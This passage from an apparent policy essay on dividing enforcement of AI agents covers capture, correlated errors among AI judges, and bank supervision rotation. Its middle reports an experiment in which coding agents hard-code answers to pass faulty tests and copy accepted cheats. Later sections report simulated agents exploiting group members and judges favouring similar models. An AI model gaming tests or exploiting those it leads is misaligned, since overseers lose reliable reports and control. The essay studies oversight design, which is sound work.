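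The justices tied the exception to history. The first two national banks, which Congress founded in 1791 and 1816, influenced monetary policy without being under the president's full control, and the Federal Reserve follows in their tradition. Sotomayor asked why the principle should stop at monetary policy. An AI regulator could hardly use the exception as it stands, because no comparable body existed in the eighteenth century.

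The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress could also forbid a commission to act without a minimum number of members, or require enough votes that one party could not act alone. Either rule would make abusive action harder, but neither would force a commission to act. A president who wanted to protect a company could fire members until the commission had too few to act.

The Court may also have left room for protected members on a body that investigated AI companies and reported to Congress. It repeated an older distinction between the power to sue, which is executive, and powers "of an investigative and informative nature", which may only assist Congress. But such a body would lack the legal means to stop anything, and Madison thought a check needed those means.

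### One source of money and staff

Companies can also connect bodies that answer to different officials and voters. For *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*, a 2024 paper affiliated with the research organisation RAND, Kevin Wei and colleagues interviewed 17 experts about industry influence on American AI policy. Fifteen described agenda-setting, or steering officials towards some problems and away from others. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, ten the capture of academic research and nine the management of information. The experts were mostly worried about weak regulation, no regulation, or rules that favoured some goals too heavily over others.

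The interviews show what informed people believe, not how often companies succeed. But they help distinguish the kinds of influence that a divided system resists from those it doesn't. A lobbyist has to persuade each agency separately, so a second agency makes lobbying more expensive. A company that funds much of the research on AI risk can influence everyone who reads it, whether in Sacramento, Washington or Brussels, without spending more.

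The same campaign donors can also support candidates at both the federal and state levels. In August 2025, a group of technology investors and executives, including the firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, launched Leading the Future, a political fund with more than $100 million for federal and state elections.

However, AI companies do not all want the same policies. In February 2026 Anthropic gave $20 million to Public First Action, a rival group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. Rivalry between donors makes it harder for either to win over every official. But it does not protect the public where the rivals agree, and they might well agree on keeping their internal records private.

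Separate bodies can also be connected, less visibly, by the people they hire. Few people understand the most advanced AI agents, and many of those who do have worked for the companies that build them. If a federal testing centre, a European office and a nonprofit evaluator all hire from that group, all three may pick up the same assumptions about which risks are serious. This would be the cultural capture that Kwak described among bank supervisors, but in several bodies at once.

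### One set of AI models

Enforcers will probably need AI models to read the records of AI agents, because there is too much for people to read. About 1,200 agents used the unauthorised message board in OpenAI's July test alone. If several enforcers use the same model, they will all miss any breach that it overlooks. Recent measurements suggest that using models from different companies helps less than one might hope.

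*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 language models on about 14,000 multiple-choice questions, and 349 models on about 12,000. When two models both got a question in the first set wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the second set, the figures were 42% and 13%.

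Some of this agreement is expected, since one wrong answer is often more plausible than the others. But the pattern is still worrying. Models agreed more on their errors when they came from the same company or shared an architecture. More accurate models also agreed more on their errors, even when they had neither in common.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for accuracy. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will, by chance, be both right or both wrong on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, of questions. A simple version of the measure is

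κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

If the two models are both right or both wrong on 91% of questions, κ is 0.09 / 0.18, or 0.5. Independent errors would give zero. Goel and colleagues' full version also accounts for which wrong answer each model prefers and how strongly. Across 130 models, more capable models were more similar, even when they came from different developers.

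Goel and colleagues also asked nine models to mark the answers of 39 models without an answer key. The judges gave higher marks to models that made mistakes like their own, even after they controlled for accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family accepted 71% of a small Qwen model's answers but only 67% of a larger Llama model's, though the Llama model was more accurate on a multiple-choice version of the test. An agency that inspected a developer's agents with the developer's own model could expect similarly lenient results.

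A standard formula converts such correlations into a number of independent votes. If k judges have an average error correlation of ρ, they are worth about

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent judges. The nine models in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) had an average correlation of 0.39, so they were worth 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about 2.2. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, when independent errors would predict fewer than one. Adding more judges of the same kind would never bring the total above 1 / 0.39, or about 2.6. This is the same sort of limit that a common cause places on the number of useful enforcers.

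*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that using models from different companies made almost no difference to how correlated their errors were. On one benchmark, the average correlation was 0.42 among leading models from different providers and 0.40 among Google's Gemini models. Six leading models were equivalent to only 1.9 independent judges. Adding five open-weight models, which anyone can download, raised that figure to 3.8. On a second benchmark, adding them raised it from 2.0 to 3.1.

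Using a different type of AI judge doesn't guarantee different mistakes either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with decision models from two vendors and found that the two types tended to err on the same items, but it did not establish why. Shared training data may be the cause. The human raters who supplied the correct answers may also have disagreed with each other, in which case some of the models' apparent errors may not have been errors.

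Independence also has to be weighed against accuracy. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) explains that a lower correlation does not necessarily mean fewer shared errors. Suppose two good inspectors each miss 5% of breaches, with a correlation of 0.5. They will both miss the same breach about 2.6% of the time (0.05² + 0.5 × 0.05 × 0.95). Two poor inspectors who each miss 20%, with a correlation of only 0.1, will both miss the same breach 5.6% of the time. The second pair is much more independent but lets through about twice as many breaches.

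People are not fully independent either, but they may be more independent than models. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average error correlation of 0.77 among three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions, and gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. By the formula above, three such models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. The models were old by 2026, and the human figure comes from other questions. Still, the gap is a reason to keep some human inspectors even after AI models become more accurate than any of them.

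### How a bad decision spreads

Agents can also pick up a fault from each other while they work, whether enforcers police those agents or use them. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) describes 17 preregistered experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them running on a single OpenAI model. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. Agents were told not to tamper with the tests or write code aimed at particular test inputs, and to report any task they could not complete. An agent cheated if it got its code past the faulty test anyway, for example by hard-coding the expected answer.

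In the first experiment, 7% of agents that worked alone cheated. Vaid then gave agents a shared record of their teammates' work, in which an automatic check had labelled each submission as accepted or rejected. Of the agents that saw a cheating submission accepted, 94% cheated too, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Rejecting the cheats gave only partial protection. In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them still cheated. Adding a note to the record that an audit had overturned the cheat's approval reduced copying from 96% to 68%. Early warnings worked better. When an honest teammate warned that the test was faulty, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat was not yet labelled in the record, but 82% cheated if it was already marked as accepted.

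Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each. Each agent could see the latest code of six neighbours. The share of other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Overall, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. In networks where planted honest agents posted warnings, the share three rounds later was 12% instead of 30%.

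If these results carry over to enforcement, one body's mistaken approval can weaken the others. If an inspectorate lets a financial agent take a forbidden shortcut, agents elsewhere that read the decision may treat it as permission, even where another regulator forbids the shortcut. AI inspectors sharing a case file might also copy each other's leniency. Both are guesses, since all of Vaid's agents were programmers. The results also suggest that a second enforcer should be able to object before the first approves something, because a later objection does much less good.

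The experiments have other limits. Vaid planted the first cheat in most of them, and no agent cheated on a second problem in the large networks. The choice of model also mattered a lot. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. But Vaid cites another 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did. Mixing models might therefore stop a fault from spreading, but a buyer should test the mixture first.

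### What independence would require

No one person or party should be able to dismiss the heads of all the bodies that could act against a developer, though someone must be able to remove each head for corruption. Since *Slaughter*, a new federal commission adds little independence of this kind in the United States, because the president can dismiss its members as easily as cabinet secretaries. A state attorney general, a court or a foreign regulator adds much more, because the president cannot dismiss them.

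Separate appointments do little to keep bodies independent if one official controls all their budgets. Sotomayor noted that presidents could influence commissions through the budget even while the law protected their members. The bodies therefore need different funders, or funding that nobody can withdraw for several years. Montesquieu's yearly grants would be a poor fit for an inspectorate, because a captured legislature would have a chance every year to cut off its funding.

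Independent information is harder to arrange, because the developer usually holds the evidence. At least one body needs a source that the developer does not control, such as victims, employees or the company whose computers the agent was using. A law could also require developers to send copies of their agents' logs to an outside custodian while the agents are still working, before anyone has a reason to alter the logs. The bodies should reach their findings separately before comparing them. Laffont and Martimort's model suggests that this makes it cheaper to keep officials honest, and Vaid's results suggest that it would stop one mistaken approval from influencing the rest.

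Enforcers can test whether their tools fail independently. Suppose an outside team hides 1,000 breaches in agents' records and three enforcers each miss 100. If their errors are independent, all three should miss the same breach only about once. If they all miss the same 40, the enforcers share a blind spot, and a fourth with similar tools would probably share it too. Adding a different kind of model or some human inspectors would help more, provided they can catch some of those 40. The test covers only breaches that somebody knows how to plant, though, and agents far more capable than their overseers might find others that every tool misses.

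## Do rival enforcers become stricter or more lenient?

Even enforcers with separate bosses, budgets and sources of information affect one another, because each knows the others exist. Supporters of rivalry expect it to make enforcers stricter, since a regulator that overlooks a breach will be embarrassed when another finds it. Critics expect it to reward leniency, since a regulator that cracks down may lose firms, and their fees, to a more lenient one. Both can happen, and the outcome seems to depend largely on who chooses the enforcer.

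### Who does the choosing

Albrecht, Bronfman and Messenheimer (1996), in *Regulatory Regimes*, studied two American agencies, one that regulates share trading and one that regulates futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something later at a price fixed now. In their model, traders bear two costs: the fraud they expect to suffer and the expense of the rules against it. The best rules minimize the total. Albrecht and colleagues think a regulator with no rival will usually write too many rules, because it fears having to explain a fraud to Congress and pays less attention to what the rules cost.

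Suppose traders can choose among three markets that offer much the same thing (the numbers are invented).

| Rules | Cost of fraud to the trader | Cost of the rules | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light | 5 | 1 | 6 |
| Moderate | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Strict | 1 | 6 | 7 |

The traders will go to the market with moderate rules. The strict regulator then has a reason to relax, and the lax one has a reason to tighten. Rivalry doesn't help if traders need both products, such as shares and a futures contract that insures them against a fall in price. They then have to follow both regulators' rules, and each regulator ignores the business that the other loses because of its rules, much as the sellers of red and green parking permits did. Albrecht and colleagues conclude that rivalry produces more efficient rules for substitutes, and a single regulator does so for products that people use together. All three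 had recently worked for the futures agency, which some critics wanted to merge with its rival, but that doesn't affect whether their reasoning is sound.

The favorable result for substitutes requires that whoever picks the market also suffers the fraud. If brokers picked the regulator and their customers suffered the fraud, the brokers would consider only the cost of the rules and choose the lightest ones. An AI company that chose its own inspector, as it would in Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets, would be in the same position as the brokers, because much of the harm its agents do may fall on strangers. By contrast, a suburb that switched police departments was choosing on behalf of the residents the police protected.

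### Two supervisors for the same bank

The best evidence on how two enforcers treat the same firm comes from American banks. A bank can get its charter, or licence to operate, from the federal government or from a state. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, the state's banking department and either the Federal Reserve or the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits. All of these supervisors rate banks on the same scale, from 1 for a sound bank to 5 for one in serious danger. A bad rating raises the price of a bank's deposit insurance and can prevent it from merging or opening branches.

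A simple comparison of state and federal ratings would be weak evidence of which supervisor is more lenient, because banks choose their charters and weak banks may prefer one kind of supervisor. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by using a 1994 law meant to reduce red tape. Under the law, state and federal supervisors take turns examining a healthy state bank, with 12 months between examinations (18 for smaller banks).

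The schedule takes no account of how the bank is doing. Over many years, federal examiners should therefore find a given bank in no worse condition, on average, than state examiners do. Agarwal and colleagues used confidential ratings from 1996 to 2010 and in effect estimated

rating = the bank's usual level + the usual level for that quarter + b × F,

where F is 1 if a federal agency led the examination and 0 if the state did. The first term removes lasting differences between banks, and the second removes booms and recessions that affect all banks. What remains, b, is the effect of changing the supervisor.

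Federal supervisors gave banks worse ratings than state supervisors did. The difference was about a third of the typical variation in a bank's rating over time, and it hardly changed when Agarwal and colleagues controlled for each bank's profits, size and capital. It was largest in the ratings of bank management, where examiners have the most discretion. Federal supervisors also downgraded banks almost twice as often, while state supervisors issued more of the upgrades.

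| Banks | Federal share of downgrades | Federal share of upgrades |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised by the Federal Reserve and a state | 73% | 35% |
| Supervised by the FDIC and a state | 60% | 46% |
| All | 62% | 45% |

On average, a bank's rating got worse by about 0.07 of a point after a federal examination and improved by about 0.05 after the next state one. These averages are small because most examinations don't change the rating.

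During federal turns, the banks held more capital, acknowledged more bad loans and reported lower profits, but their lending grew at the same rate. Some of the changes began in the two quarters before the federal examiners arrived. This is a point in favour of rivalry, because the prospect of a stricter enforcer changed the banks' conduct while the lenient one was still in charge.

To check whether the harsher ratings were simply too harsh, Agarwal and colleagues looked at what happened to the banks later. A bank was 40 per cent more likely to become a "problem bank" (one rated 4 or 5) if the past gap between its federal and state ratings was one standard deviation wider. This test is partly circular because the same supervisors assign those ratings, but other measures avoid this problem. The gap was also wider in states where more banks failed, where banks had repaid less of their bailout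 money, and where the FDIC sold failed banks' assets at larger discounts.

None of this proves that lenient supervision caused the failures. A slump in a state could both ruin its banks and make its supervisors more lenient. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that a causal interpretation would require further assumptions, and that the ideal number of troubled banks is not zero. In 2013 they wrote that inconsistency adversely impacts regulation, but in the journal version published the next year, Agarwal and colleagues (2014) wrote only that it "may adversely impact" regulation.

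### Taking turns is weaker than acting together

Before the rotation began, both supervisors oversaw each state bank in every period. Agarwal and colleagues compared state banks in the two years before and after the change with similar federally chartered banks, whose supervision had stayed the same. The state banks' ratings improved, and they reported fewer bad loans and held slightly less capital. This was probably because they now had to satisfy the stricter supervisor only half the time, rather than because they had suddenly become safer.

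Having two examiners alternate can make a fault much less likely to be caught than having both examine the bank every year. Suppose a federal examiner has a 0.6 chance of catching a particular fault and a state examiner has a 0.3 chance, independently. If both examine the bank every year, the chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.4 × 0.7, or 0.72. If they alternate, the chance is 0.6 in the federal examiner's years and 0.3 in the state examiner's, for an average of 0.45.

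Agarwal and colleagues doubted two more favorable explanations of the rotation. One was that it might work like a clinic, where a nurse handles routine checks and a doctor sees the patient less often. But a nurse would not keep reversing the doctor's diagnoses, as the states did with their upgrades. The states were also most lenient when local economies were doing badly, which is when a bank most needs a thorough examination. The other was that a friendly state examiner might learn things that a bank would hide from a tough federal one. But banks already faced both kinds of supervisor before the rotation, so it gave examiners no new way to get that information.

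Two agencies that share the oversight of AI agents could halve the developer's paperwork by alternating their inspections. If they do, the banking evidence suggests that each agency should at least be free to act at any time, even when it is the other's turn to inspect.

### Why the states were softer

State supervisors might have been lenient because they cared about the local economy, because they lacked skill and money, or because the banks had captured them. Agarwal and colleagues tested each explanation by checking where and when the gap between federal and state ratings widened.

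The local economy mattered most. When a state's unemployment rate rose by one standard deviation, the gap grew by about 50 per cent, and a similar fall in house price growth widened it by about 20 per cent. Closing a bank in a slump takes away jobs and loans that the state can hardly spare, while a federal agency is less concerned with where the jobs are.

The gap was also smaller in states that spent more of their budgets on training and had more examiners with over five years' experience. The number of examiners per bank made no clear difference, nor did the size of the budget relative to the assets under supervision.

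Most of the tests found no evidence of capture. States with more corruption convictions of officials were no more lenient than others, and a ranking of states' integrity laws did not predict leniency either. Agarwal and colleagues also tested the "revolving door", meaning officials' hope of a later job in the industry. They collected examiners' CVs from a networking website and counted how many had moved to jobs in finance. The states that sent the most examiners into finance were stricter, although they should have been the most lenient if the revolving door explained leniency. This may be because good examiners are harder to fool and also find finance jobs more easily.

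This is useful evidence against the simplest revolving-door theory, but it isn't conclusive. The share of examiners who leave for finance reflects their talent as well as their temptation to go easy on future employers, and the two effects could partly cancel out. The tests also explain only the gap between state and federal supervisors. If banks had influenced both equally, there would be no gap, and the tests would not detect any capture.

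State supervisors were also especially lenient with large banks. Large banks pay higher fees, employ more people, are harder to understand and can more easily afford to change their charter, so this finding fits every explanation.

An official who spares a bank to save local jobs is not corrupt, but helps the bank as much as a corrupt one would. For AI agents, this suggests giving some authority to a body that would lose little if the developer had to cut back. California has a lot of tax revenue and many jobs at stake in its AI companies. The European Commission has less at stake in American AI companies, though perhaps not in European ones. For banks, Agarwal and colleagues similarly recommend tripwires that let a distant regulator intervene, especially in bad times and with large institutions.

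### The state supervisors' reply

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), which represents the state officials, objected strongly to the study's first draft. It complained in a letter to the economists that they had not consulted any state regulator and did not understand how supervision works (CSBS 2012). CSBS said that state and federal examiners talk constantly, often attend the same meetings, and usually agree on a joint examination's final rating, whichever agency leads it. Esther George, president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Kansas City, likewise told Rehm in *Are State Regulators Too Lax?* that the main differences are who signs the report and who discusses it with the banker.

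If that is right, the ratings are not independent. But this makes the result harder to explain, because close cooperation should have brought the ratings together. The signature predicted the rating for 15 years, which it should not have done if it were a formality.

California's banking commissioner, Bill Haraf, objected that a bank's condition can change in the 12 to 18 months between examinations. Amit Seru, one of the four economists, replied that he saw no reason for such changes always to go in the same direction. The rotation seems to support Seru's answer, since a declining bank would be in worse shape at each state examination than at the federal one before it. Haraf also argued that the study was biased because two of the economists worked for the Federal Reserve, one of the supervisors being compared. Seru replied that the ratings are confidential, so outsiders need a partner with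 access, and that the Federal Reserve had not influenced the text. The confidentiality is still a weakness, because CSBS could not check the calculations itself.

CSBS also pointed out that 86 per cent of the draft's observations came from banks that the FDIC shared with the states, and that the FDIC was more likely to both downgrade and upgrade these banks. This would suggest that the FDIC changed ratings more often, not that it was stricter. The later figures do not fit this objection, because the FDIC issued 60 per cent of these banks' downgrades but only 46 per cent of their upgrades.

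The states had a stronger argument when they said that a harsher rating isn't necessarily a better one. Examiners have to use judgement, and one who knows the area may see that a bank can recover, or may fix a problem without a downgrade. CSBS thought the tension between a local supervisor and a national one protected banks from "both laxity and overzealousness". The data on bank failures are evidence against this defence, but federal examiners may still have been too severe at times.

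CSBS's best argument came from the financial crisis. The draft began with Washington Mutual, the largest American bank ever to fail, but no state had supervised that bank. The federal Office of Thrift Supervision regulated it, with the FDIC as the backup regulator. CSBS also said that none of the largest banks rescued by taxpayers had ever received a formal enforcement action or a problem-bank rating from federal agencies. In November 2008, Citigroup still had a middling rating of 3 for its access to cash, even though the federal regulator of its national banks was close to having to shut them.

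So federal supervisors are not strict by nature. A national regulator may be as reluctant to act against a nationally important bank as a state regulator is to act against one important to its state. If so, adding a higher level of government helps with medium-sized firms but not with the largest, which probably include the leading AI developers.

In the abstract of their first draft, the economists attributed some of the states' leniency to capture (Agarwal, Lucca and colleagues 2012), but they later backed away from that claim. CSBS called the charge insulting and said the economists had no evidence for it. Seru told Rehm that he could not conclusively show that states went easy on banks to protect their budgets, and in the 2013 version the economists found no support for corruption.

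Seru still thinks the system needs reform. In *Fixing the Fracture*, written in 2025 for Stanford University's economic policy institute (SIEPR), he argues that regulators shifted blame and acted too late before Silicon Valley Bank and First Republic Bank failed in 2023. Both banks were far too large for the rotation he and his colleagues studied, so these failures illustrate his argument more than they test it.

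### When banks could switch

Under the rotation, a bank had to accept whichever supervisor came next, but it could escape the rotation by changing its charter. Before 2008 some banks seem to have changed charters to avoid scrutiny. Countrywide Financial, a mortgage lender, moved to the Office of Thrift Supervision in 2007. Its previous regulators had been examining its property appraisals more closely and had criticised one of its riskier types of loan, according to the official inquiry into the financial crisis, cited by Agarwal and colleagues. Arthur Burns, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, had warned in 1974 that bank regulators might compete to be lax.

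In *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings*, Rezende (2014) tested whether banks generally get better ratings after switching between state and national charters. Banks that switch may differ from banks that stay, so he used the fees that chartering authorities charge, which can lead a bank to switch for reasons unrelated to its health. He found that banks got better ratings after switching in either direction. They also failed more often than other banks with the same ratings, which suggests that the new ratings were too generous. Rezende thinks these results are consistent with regulators competing for banks by rating newcomers more generously than the banks they already supervise.

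The rotation study and Rezende's results point to different causes of leniency. Under the rotation, states were more lenient than federal agencies, mainly for local reasons. When banks switched regulators, both state and federal regulators became more lenient towards the banks that had chosen them. Agarwal and colleagues found that more new banks set up in the states with the most lenient supervisors, so the two causes can also reinforce each other.

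The Dodd-Frank Act, the financial reform law of 2010, now restricts charter changes by troubled banks, and the Federal Reserve's *Interagency Statement on Restrictions on Conversions of Troubled Banks* (2012) explains how the agencies apply the restriction. A bank that sees trouble coming before its examiners do can presumably still switch charters before the restriction applies.

Many switches between regulators have innocent reasons. A law professor quoted by the Richmond Fed says that small banks have moved to state charters since the crisis because a state regulator is more likely to answer the phone. Chase Manhattan took a state charter in 1995 and its successor returned to a national one in 2004, and neither switch was an obvious attempt to escape discipline. In the 1980s, the future customers of a gas pipeline in Southern California joined the gas company in asking for federal instead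 of state regulation, and got cheaper gas. A switch is less worrying when the people whom the regulator protects want it too.

The freedom to choose a regulator can even make capture less profitable. Suppose an agency offers a firm a monopoly worth $10 million a year, but a second agency can license competitors. If the firm thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that the second agency will leave its monopoly alone, it will pay at most $4 million a year for it. The agencies could agree to respect each other's monopolies, but the agreement may not last, because the more valuable a monopoly is, the more a competitor would pay either agency to break the agreement.

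This protection works against favours that depend on keeping others out. It does nothing against leniency, because a firm that wants to escape inspection needs only one agency that will accept it without inspecting it. Switching also favours large firms, which can afford lawyers to find the most convenient regulator. The freedom to switch may therefore reduce the capture Stigler described but worsen corrosive capture.

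An AI company that could move its agents from a strict jurisdiction to a lax one would have the same options as Countrywide. A rule like the one for troubled banks could stop a developer from changing regulators during an investigation. The old regulator could also keep its authority over anything the agents did before the move.

### How large a group can be before its leader cheats

The situation differs when the people who can leave are the ones an authority mistreats. In *The Delegation Dilemma*, Mukhopadhyay, Filos-Ratsikas and Danassis (2026) examine how well such departures discipline the authority. In their model, agents can act alone or share costs by joining a group in which one of them, the centre, makes the decisions. The centre may exploit the other members, who can leave.

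Each group pays a fixed cost κ every round, split equally among its m members, including the centre. An agent on its own pays all of κ. A member other than the centre also loses ℓ per round, because it has given up control of its own affairs. Joining is worthwhile if

κ/m + ℓ ≤ κ, which means that m ≥ κ / (κ − ℓ).

With the paper's values of κ = 1 and ℓ = 0.6, m must be at least 2.5, so the smallest group worth joining has three members. In a pair, a member would bear 0.5 + 0.6 = 1.1, more than the 1 it would bear alone. In a group of three, it would bear about 0.93.

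The upper limit comes from the centre's temptation. It can take an amount d from a member in every round, and the member cannot leave until L rounds have passed. After each round there is a chance δ that the game continues, so later payoffs count for less. The centre's expected gain from exploiting one member is

d × (1 + δ + … + δ^(L − 1)) = d(1 − δ^L) / (1 − δ).

When the L rounds are over, the member leaves with probability α. The centre then shares the cost with one fewer, so its own share rises from κ/m to κ/(m − 1). The increase is κ/(m(m − 1)) per round, and it lasts for the rest of the game. The expected loss is

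αδ^L / (1 − δ) × κ / (m(m − 1)).

The centre does better by treating everyone fairly if the loss is at least as large as the gain, which means

m(m − 1) ≤ ακδ^L / (d(1 − δ^L)).

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues set d at 0.4, δ at 0.99 and L at 5. If an exploited member always leaves (α = 1), the right-hand side is about 48.5. A group of seven meets the condition, because 7 × 6 is 42, but a group of eight does not, because 8 × 7 is 56. In the larger group, each member is worth too little to the centre for its departure to matter. The centre cannot get around the condition by exploiting several members at once, because it loses more from each further departure than from the last.

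For every one of 30 agents to belong to a group that is both worth joining and fairly run, each group must have three to seven members. That requires at least five centres (30/7, rounded up) and at most ten (30/3). The minimum rises if exploited members are less likely to leave.

| Chance that an exploited member leaves | Largest group that is treated fairly | Fewest centres for 30 agents |
|---|---|---|
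| 1 | 7 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 6 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 6 |
| 0.25 | 4 | 8 |

Below a chance of about one in eight, the limit falls under three, and no group is both worth joining and safe from exploitation. This is a serious problem for anything hard to detect, including much of the harm AI agents might do. A long wait before members can leave also lowers the limit. The largest fair group has 16 members if they can leave after every round, but only three if they have to wait 20 rounds.

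This is an argument for polycentric governance that does not depend on local knowledge or on the number of officials someone would have to bribe. If hospitals relied on a certifier to check their AI agents, losing one angry hospital would matter to a certifier with seven clients but hardly at all to one with 7,000. The large certifier's clients could restore the threat by leaving together, a possibility the model omits. But small certifiers would struggle to pay for good tests, and in the model members join large groups for the same savings from size.

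Groups larger than the limit of seven can exist, so the limit is also not a prediction of group size. Members may stay in a group that exploits them if they would be worse off alone. Courts, auditors or the risk of a bad reputation could keep the centre honest in a group of any size.

### What thirty AI agents did

Mukhopadhyay and colleagues then ran ten simulations in which AI agents played the game. Each simulation had 30 agents, all using GPT-6 Luna, one of OpenAI's smaller models, and lasted 20 periods of five rounds. The researchers instructed every agent to maximise its own total payoff. In five runs, all the agents began in one large group under a randomly chosen centre. In the other five, each agent began alone. Between periods, agents could leave their group, join another or volunteer to lead a new one. Exploited members had to leave at the end of the period.

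Mukhopadhyay and colleagues called a period polycentric if at least two groups had between three and seven members. By this measure, 117 of the 200 periods were polycentric: 55 of the 100 that followed a centralised start and 62 of the 100 that followed a decentralised one. Every run, including those that began under one leader, produced several centres at some point. But the groups did not stay at a safe size. They attracted members who wanted to share costs, sometimes growing to as many as 14, then exploited them, lost them and formed again.

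Having several centres did not protect the members either. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues added up the agents' gains compared with acting alone. After a centralised start, the centres took 104.4 per cent of the gains, so the ordinary members as a group would have been better off without any centres. After a decentralised start, the centres took 91.9 per cent and left 8.1 per cent for everyone else. Members were also exploited less often after a decentralised start, in 42.2 per cent of their rounds after the first period, compared with 52.9 per cent after a centralised start.

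The centres behaved this way even though every victim left, because they could often replace the victims. The theory assumes that a lost member leaves a permanent gap. In the simulations, new members could join at the next opportunity, and former members eventually got the option to return. Some centres wrote in their explanations that they were counting on this.

Under the paper's own values, the protection that exit gives depends heavily on how quickly a centre can fill the gap. If it could do so after a single period of five rounds, its loss would last only five rounds, and the largest group it would treat fairly would have two members. That is below the minimum of three for a group worth joining, so exit would protect no such group. The gap would have to last about 14 rounds for exit to protect a group of three, and about 200 rounds, twice the length of a simulation, to protect a group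 of seven.

The same thing could happen to a certifier of AI agents. If disappointed hospitals leave every year and as many new ones sign up, the certifier loses nothing. The time it takes to replace departing clients would therefore be a better measure of how well exit works than the number who leave.

The choice of model affected how centres used their power. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues took 1,988 situations in which a Luna centre had decided whether to exploit its members and gave the same situations to GPT-6 Sol, a larger model. Sol began new exploitation in 41.8 per cent of them and Luna in 31.8 per cent. In groups within the supposedly safe range of three to seven, Sol did so in 31.5 per cent and Luna in 20.8 per cent. When Luna did exploit, it picked a somewhat larger share of the available members. The two models differed much less in their willingness to lead. Luna volunteered in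 96.5 per cent of matched cases and Sol in 99.2 per cent, so an agent's readiness to take charge is a poor predictor of how it will behave afterwards.

Their explanations differed most in the 440 situations where Sol exploited members and Luna did not. An automatic analysis of the wording found that Luna's explanations were mostly about the higher costs if members left, while Sol's were mostly about members who would stay or newcomers who would replace those who left. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues acknowledge that such explanations may not reveal what caused a decision. But on this evidence, the threat of members leaving may not restrain a more capable model that judges the threat to be empty, even if it restrains a less capable one.

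Ten runs of a stylised game can't support a much stronger conclusion. The runs came in five matched pairs, which gives only five independent comparisons between the two starts, so some of the difference may be luck. Sol only answered isolated questions about situations that Luna had created. A society of Sol agents might learn to avoid bad centres or might collapse into acting alone. The instructions also described exploitation neutrally, as an "alternative treatment" that moved points from one agent to another, and told the agents that nothing but points counted. The rates are weak evidence of what either model would do with authority over people.

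The design probably made exit weaker than it needs to be, because only the victim and the centre knew about the exploitation and agents could not warn each other. A newcomer could therefore join a centre that had just driven out half its members without knowing why they had left. A public record of complaints, like the open hearings of Valencia's Water Tribunal, would warn newcomers and make it much harder for a centre with a bad record to replace the members it lost.

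## Can divided enforcers keep up with agents more capable than they are?

Somebody has to notice that an AI agent misbehaved before hospitals can leave a bad certifier or one agency can embarrass another. An honest enforcer that is less capable than the agents may miss the misbehavior even when it has the records, and dividing its authority can make this worse by spreading scarce expertise across more offices.

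### One large budget or three small ones

As an illustration, imagine one well-funded enforcer that detects a particular breach with probability 0.6. The government could instead split the same budget among three bodies that search independently. If each detects the breach with probability 0.3, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.7³, or 0.657, which is slightly better. If each manages only 0.2, the chance is 1 − 0.8³, or 0.488, which is clearly worse. The break-even point solves

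1 − (1 − p)³ = 0.6, so p is about 0.26.

Each small body therefore needs about 44 per cent of the large one's ability on a third of the budget. That seems realistic if the money mostly pays for inspectors' time, since the first few inspectors will find the easiest breaches. It is unrealistic if most of the money pays for a testing laboratory, which costs a small body as much as a large one.

These averages also don't show which breaches each body misses. Suppose half of all breaches are simple and half are subtle. The large enforcer catches 90 per cent of the simple ones and 30 per cent of the subtle ones. Each small body catches 60 per cent of the simple ones and none of the subtle ones, because it can't afford the tools. The averages are still 0.6 and 0.3, as in the first example, but three small bodies together no longer catch more breaches than the large one.

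| Share of breaches that are subtle | Caught by one large enforcer | Caught by at least one of three small ones |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 94% |
| 10% | 84% | 84% |
| 50% | 60% | 47% |
| 90% | 36% | 9% |

The small bodies all fail on the same cases, even though nobody has captured them and they may have different bosses and funders. If more capable agents commit subtler breaches, every enforcer's results will get worse, and those of the small bodies will do so faster.

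### What detection is worth if nobody can stop the agent

Noam Kolt, a legal scholar, points out that monitoring identifies problems but does not penalise or prevent them. In *Governing AI Agents*, Kolt (2026) allows that agents might behave differently when watched. Apart from that effect, detecting a breach reduces harm only if someone can act on it in time.

The three bodies in the earlier example each have a 0.3 chance of detecting a breach. If only one of them can halt an agent, there is a 0.3 chance that it finds the breach itself and a 0.357 chance that it misses the breach and at least one of the others finds it. If it acts in time on half of the others' warnings, the three bodies stop the agent about 48 per cent of the time. The single enforcer stops the agent 60 per cent of the time if it can halt whatever it detects. To match that, the body that can halt the agent would have to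 act in time on 84 per cent of the warnings.

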